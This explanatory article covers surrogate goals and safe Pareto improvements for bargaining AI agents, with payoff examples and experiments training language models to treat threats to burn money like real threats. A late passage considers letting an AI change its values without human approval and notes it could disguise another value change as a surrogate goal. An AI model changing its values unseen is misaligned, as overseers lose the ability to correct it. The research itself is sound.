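A *surrogate goal* is an extra goal given to a bargaining agent so that others will threaten something its principal, the person or group it acts for, doesn't care about. It can make conflicts between agents less harmful, but it won't stop them from binding themselves to incompatible demands or help them agree on what is fair. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016 while at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent severe conflict between AI systems, according to the Center's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann coined the name a year later in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, where he compared the new goal to a "honeypot". Yudkowsky independently had a similar idea.

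### A threat to burn money

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, a 2026 paper by Oesterheld and four colleagues, gives an example. Alice tells the AI agent representing Bob's business that she will spend 100 dollars on advertisements attacking him unless the business leaves the local market. But Bob has told his agent to treat Alice burning 100 dollars as exactly as bad as the advertisements. Alice can therefore threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses the same 100 dollars she would have spent on advertisements, but Bob is unharmed.

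Suppose Bob would lose 400 dollars and Alice would gain 200 if he left the market, and Bob would lose 1,000 dollars if the advertisements ran. His agent gives in to 60 per cent of threats, and Alice carries out the rest.

| | Threat of advertisements | Threat to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's average loss | 640 | 240 |
| Alice's average gain | 80 | 80 |

Alice loses nothing by switching, so she has no reason to resist the change. She would resist if Bob's agent just stopped giving in. Bob also doesn't have to guess how likely she was to threaten him, as he would if he wanted to pay her to leave him alone. The surrogate goal removes the damage from failed threats, but Alice still threatens Bob, and he still loses 240 dollars on average because his agent gives in as often as before.

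Since Alice gains nothing by switching either, she might threaten to run the advertisements anyway. Bob could break the tie by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to that threat. But a threatener who hasn't noticed the surrogate goal would then face a more stubborn agent than before, and Bob would suffer more advertisements. He could also give Alice a small reason to switch by having the agent mind 99 burnt dollars as much as 100 dollars of advertisements.

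Alice will switch only if she believes that the agent really minds burnt money. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Bob is bluffing and the agent will ignore the burning. Her threat to burn 100 dollars then works 54 per cent of the time and brings her 62 dollars on average, so she goes back to the advertisements. To make up for her doubt, the agent would have to mind 61 burnt dollars as much as 100 dollars of advertisements. But a discount that large would raise the average gain of a threatener who had no doubts from 80 dollars to about 96, which could encourage more threats.

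Baumann wanted surrogate goals to be *threatener-neutral*, meaning they should not change the other side's reasons for making threats. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018), he listed private information among the main obstacles. In *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019), he modelled the case where only the threatener knows how much she would lose by carrying out each threat, for example in reputation.

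Suppose running advertisements that attack Bob would cost half of his possible rivals only 50 dollars, because the advertisements also win them customers. It would cost the other half 150, because onlookers would think less of them. If Bob's agent treats a rival burning 100 dollars as equivalent to the advertisements, the first group will keep threatening to advertise. The second group will threaten to burn money instead, but its threats are now 50 dollars cheaper to carry out, so it has more reason to make them. No single amount would get the first group to switch without giving the second group more reason to make threats.

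### Teaching language models to mind burnt money

Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give this goal to language models. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a company called ScamCo wants a restaurant owner to pay for a listing in its directory. In one version it threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, and in another it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending 100 dollars baking pineapple pizzas. The researchers ran each version 20 times to estimate how often the model gave in.

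The researchers first had to change how the models behaved by default. Some models tended never to give in, which would have made the test trivial, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. They adjusted the instructions until the models gave in to some real threats and refused others. They then compared four ways of making a model treat threats to burn money like ordinary threats.

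- *Prompting*: the instructions explain surrogate goals and ask the model to adopt one.
- *Fine-tuning*: further training teaches the model to respond to threats to burn money as it would to the matching ordinary threats.
- *Three steps*: the model first checks whether a scenario contains a threat to burn money, then rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and finally responds to the rewritten version. Each step is a separate conversation.
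- *Three steps with a trained translator*: further training improves the rewriting.

The separate conversations matter because a model that knew the threat was harmless to its user might refuse more often. If Bob's agent gave in to only 30 per cent of threats to burn money, Alice would lose 10 dollars on average by making one, and she would return to advertisements.

Fine-tuning matched the models' usual responses most closely, the three-step methods came a close second, and prompting did much worse. But an agent with this goal should also behave normally when nobody is making a threat. Bob wouldn't want his agent to campaign against artists who burn banknotes, for example. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 1,216 scenarios in which the model could stop money from being burned for reasons unrelated to threats. The three-step methods changed the model's choices by at most 1 to 5 percentage points,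 depending on the model, compared with a little over 5 for prompting and about 9 for fine-tuning. Prompting changed them by more than 10 points when the model had to answer without reasoning first. Prompting also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on some standard tests, mostly because the model refused more questions, but it did not lower GPT-4's. The researchers therefore prefer the three-step approach.

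These models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were already old when the paper appeared in April 2026, and the fine-tuning dates from April 2024. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step method gave usable responses in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Newer models may follow a simple prompt much better, so the ranking of the methods may not hold for them.

The experiment had no threatener who could choose between the two kinds of threat. It shows that a target can respond to both in nearly the same way, but not that a threatener would switch to threatening to burn money as a result. The models could also only give in or refuse. If Bob's agent could answer hostile advertisements with its own publicity campaign, it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burnt money would be.

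### Improving every outcome at once

A surrogate goal is one kind of *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would have bargained without it. The two fishing villages wouldn't need a surrogate goal if they could sign a binding contract. They could agree to work the bay together, because 4 each is the best result either can get. An agreement is harder to reach in Chicken, because each driver may expect the other to swerve, or pretend to expect it, and so turn down a coin toss that would give both a fair chance.

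*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows how to get around such disagreements in a game called "Chicken with Concede". Alice and Bob can each dare or swerve, and Bob can also concede. Alice's payoff comes first.

| | Bob dares | Bob swerves | Bob concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Alice swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

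Bob never concedes by choice, since swerving always brings him more. But conceding produces a total of 8, while the other outcomes produce at most 6, so Alice could pay him to concede and both could gain. They won't agree on a payment if each expects to get 5 by daring while the other swerves, because no division of 8 can give both of them 5.

Alice and Bob can avoid the question by playing a *token game*. Each secretly writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and they turn the papers over at the same time. The words have no effect by themselves, but both players have bound themselves in advance to act on them.

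- If at least one of them wrote "swerve", Bob concedes and Alice pays him out of her 8. She pays 3 if only she wrote "dare", 5 if only he did, and 4 if neither did.
- If both wrote "dare", they hold a lottery with a 5/12 chance of a real clash and a 7/12 chance that both swerve.

| | Bob writes "dare" | Bob writes "swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice writes "dare"** | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| **Alice writes "swerve"** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

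Each payoff *v* from the original game has become 0.5*v* + 2.5. A clash now gives each player −2 on average instead of −9, and no outcome is worse for anyone than before. A player who was certain of winning still gets 5, so neither player has to give up an optimistic view of how the original game would have gone.

Compared with swerving, daring used to gain a player 2 if the other player swerved and lose them 10 if the other player dared. Now it gains them 1 or loses them 5. In both games, daring is better only if the other player is more than 5/6 likely to swerve, so Alice and Bob should dare, and clash, as often as they would have without the token game. They also can't make the clash much milder without changing their incentives. If they got 4 each when both wrote "dare", neither would have any reason to write "swerve".

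The argument assumes that players never choose an option that is always worse than another, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption may not hold for people. In Gallo's version of the trucking game, for instance, pairs cooperated more for real money than for imaginary points. The assumption is more plausible for agents that care only about their average payoff.

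### What token games require

Alice has to know what goes on inside Bob's agent to trust a surrogate goal. A token game is easier to verify, because anyone can see afterwards whether the players did what their papers required. A court, a treaty or concern for reputation could therefore enforce it.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, imagine two countries disputing a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each can announce a claim to the disputed part or send its navy. Two announcements lead to shared control, worth 2 to each. If only one country sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0, and if both do, each gets −10. In their token game, each payoff *v* becomes 0.6*v* + 2. A country that writes "navy" alone still gets 5 on average, but the other now gets 2. They achieve this with a lottery for control of the whole seaway, which is worth 8 to the winner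 and −1 to the loser, and the country that wrote "navy" has a 2/3 chance of winning. If both write "navy", each loses 4 instead of 10. (The paper's table has 5.5, but its formula gives 4.)

If Bob couldn't concede in the game with Alice, they would have no larger total to share. Sauerberg and Oesterheld would then bring in an outsider. Alice and Bob agree always to swerve, then transfer money so that each ends up with the payoff they would have got by playing what they wrote down. If both wrote "dare", each must go from 3 to −9, so together they pay the outsider 24. They sell the right to this payment in advance. An outsider who thinks each of them has a 1/6 chance of writing "dare" should pay up to 24/36, or 2/3, which leaves each player 1/3 better off whatever they write. A clash is still as bad for the players as before, but the money they lose goes to someone who can use it. The players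 must not be able to commit to writing "dare" before the sale, because they could then push up the price.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 random two-player games to find out how often such schemes are possible. Each player had three to nine options.

| Method | Games with a safe Pareto improvement | Games where both players can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on one outcome | 7.5% | 7.5% |
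| Agree on one outcome, with payments | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| Give delegates new goals | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Give delegates new goals, with payments | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| Token game, with burning money | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Token game, with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% |

Payments helped token games far more than the other methods, but in most of the additional games only one player could gain. The other would lose nothing by agreeing but would have little reason to bother. Even when both could gain from a token game with payments, they preferred different versions of it in 63 per cent of cases, which would give them something new to bargain over. Real disputes don't have random payoffs, so these figures are better for comparing the methods than for estimating how often people or AI systems could use them.

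### When cheaper conflict raises demands

Agents can also look for a less destructive outcome after their demands have clashed. A *renegotiation program* makes its usual demand. If this leads to a conflict and the other side is also running such a program, each proposes a milder outcome, and they accept it if their proposals match. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes a version called simulated conflict, in which the agents honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

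In the race where two agents divide 100 points and each can commit to demanding 60 without the other seeing, both get nothing if both commit. A renegotiation program could instead give them 20 each, as graded punishments would, or even 40 each, which is what an agent gets by yielding to a demand for 60. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved in 2024 that, under certain assumptions, agents will choose a scheme that leaves each of them at least as well off as if it had yielded completely.

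| Each agent's payoff after a clash | Average if demands stay the same | Chance of demanding 60 once agents adjust | Average once agents adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 20% | 48 |
| 20 | 48.8 | 33% | 46.7 |
| 40 | 49.6 | 100% | 40 |

As with graded punishments, a milder clash leaves the agents better off if their demands stay the same, but not once they adjust those demands. When a clash brings 40 each, demanding 60 never does worse than waiting. Both agents then demand 60 and end up with 40 each, 8 points less than if nobody had softened the conflict.

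An agent that foresees this may refuse to take part. DiGiovanni considers two conditions that might reassure it.

- *Participation independence*: an agent demands the same as it would have if the other side had not taken part.
- *Foreknowledge independence*: an agent demands the same as it would have if it had known in advance that the other side would not take part.

The agents in the table can meet the first condition and still demand too much. Each chooses its demand without seeing what the other has done, so its demand doesn't depend on whether the other actually takes part. But each demands more because it expects the other to take part, and the second condition rules this out. DiGiovanni thinks it is still unclear which of the two conditions agents will insist on.

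A surrogate goal could satisfy the stricter condition if Bob adopts it before anyone sets a demand. An agent that minds burnt money as much as real harm has no reason to demand more, because a clash is still just as bad for it. But if Bob sets the demands himself and then hands them to the agent, he knows he won't suffer if they fail, so he may ask for more.

The right order doesn't solve the problem completely. Someone who expects failed negotiations to be harmless might choose a more aggressive agent, or hire a tougher lawyer, without noticing why. Even if nobody changed their minds, businesses that happened to use aggressive agents might do better than others, and the others would then copy them. Alice would have good reason to distrust a surrogate goal if she suspected that it came with a tougher agent.

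### A gap in the justification

Oesterheld himself has pointed out a gap in the case for these methods. Alice and Bob do better in the token game than in the original game, but that doesn't mean either should agree to it, because they might have an option that is better than both games. In the advertising example, a surrogate goal reduces Bob's average loss from 640 dollars to 240. If he could convince Alice beforehand that his agent would never give in, she might not threaten him, and he would lose nothing.

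One reply is that Bob can adopt the surrogate goal first and then let his agent decide how firmly to resist, so he doesn't have to choose between the two. Suppose the agent decides never to give in, and there is a 20 per cent chance that Alice threatens it anyway and carries out the threat. Bob then loses 200 dollars on average if she uses advertisements and nothing if she burns money. The surrogate goal helps him whether his agent is firm or yielding, as long as the goal doesn't change which policy the agent chooses or how often Alice makes threats.

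DiGiovanni and colleagues aimed for a similar result with renegotiation, by looking for changes that improve on any program an agent might have started with. This solves much of the problem, but only for agents whose demands don't rise when conflict becomes less harmful.

### Decisions that could rule these methods out

DiGiovanni thinks AI systems clever enough to fight dangerous conflicts will probably discover safe Pareto improvements for themselves, but worries that people or earlier systems could rule these methods out by mistake, which is a reason to work on them now. Surrogate goals, for example, may work only for agents that haven't yet made other bargaining commitments, so a hasty early commitment could rule them out.

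DiGiovanni gives the example of developers who forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems killed everyone, the system could never get approval for a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult a human, and thinks this would add very little risk. But the system would have to judge whether the exception applied, so its developers would need to trust it not to disguise some other change of values as a surrogate goal.

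Agents may also turn the option down for fear that the other side will demand more, as Clippy did with the two lists. Alice can respond by offering a milder outcome only if Bob doesn't raise his demands. Like Clippy, she then has to know what he would have demanded if she had refused. The 2024 proof assumes that agents can check this precisely and that they commit without seeing each other's commitments. DiGiovanni hopes to relax both assumptions. He also wants to know whether a surrogate goal could make the check unnecessary, since Alice might only have to verify that Bob had given his agent the new goal and left all the bargaining to it.

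The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models already make mistakes of this kind. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how to run the tests and what should count as a mistake (SPI stands for safe Pareto improvement). Some tests would check whether a model recommends commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements, including when a user asks for them, or fails to suggest an improvement that is clearly advisable. Others would check whether it understands the concept, reasons correctly about other parties' incentives, and gathers relevant information before a high-stakes decision. The tests would start with ordinary conversations and then move to negotiations between agents. DiGiovanni wants to concentrate on unambiguous mistakes, because changing a model's bargaining behaviour more broadly could do unexpected harm.

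According to its *Summer Update 2026*, the Center on Long-Term Risk held a workshop in February, published its research agenda in April, and then posted a short report on its first tests of whether models would make commitments that unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements. It was also building a benchmark of how well models understand and reason about these improvements. A shortage of researchers was holding up the work, so the Center planned a four-week course for August, partly to find people to hire.

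DiGiovanni's impression in April was that models mostly reasoned poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even when he gave them plenty of background material. He thinks clear mistakes may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and he doesn't know how well results from current models will apply to later ones.
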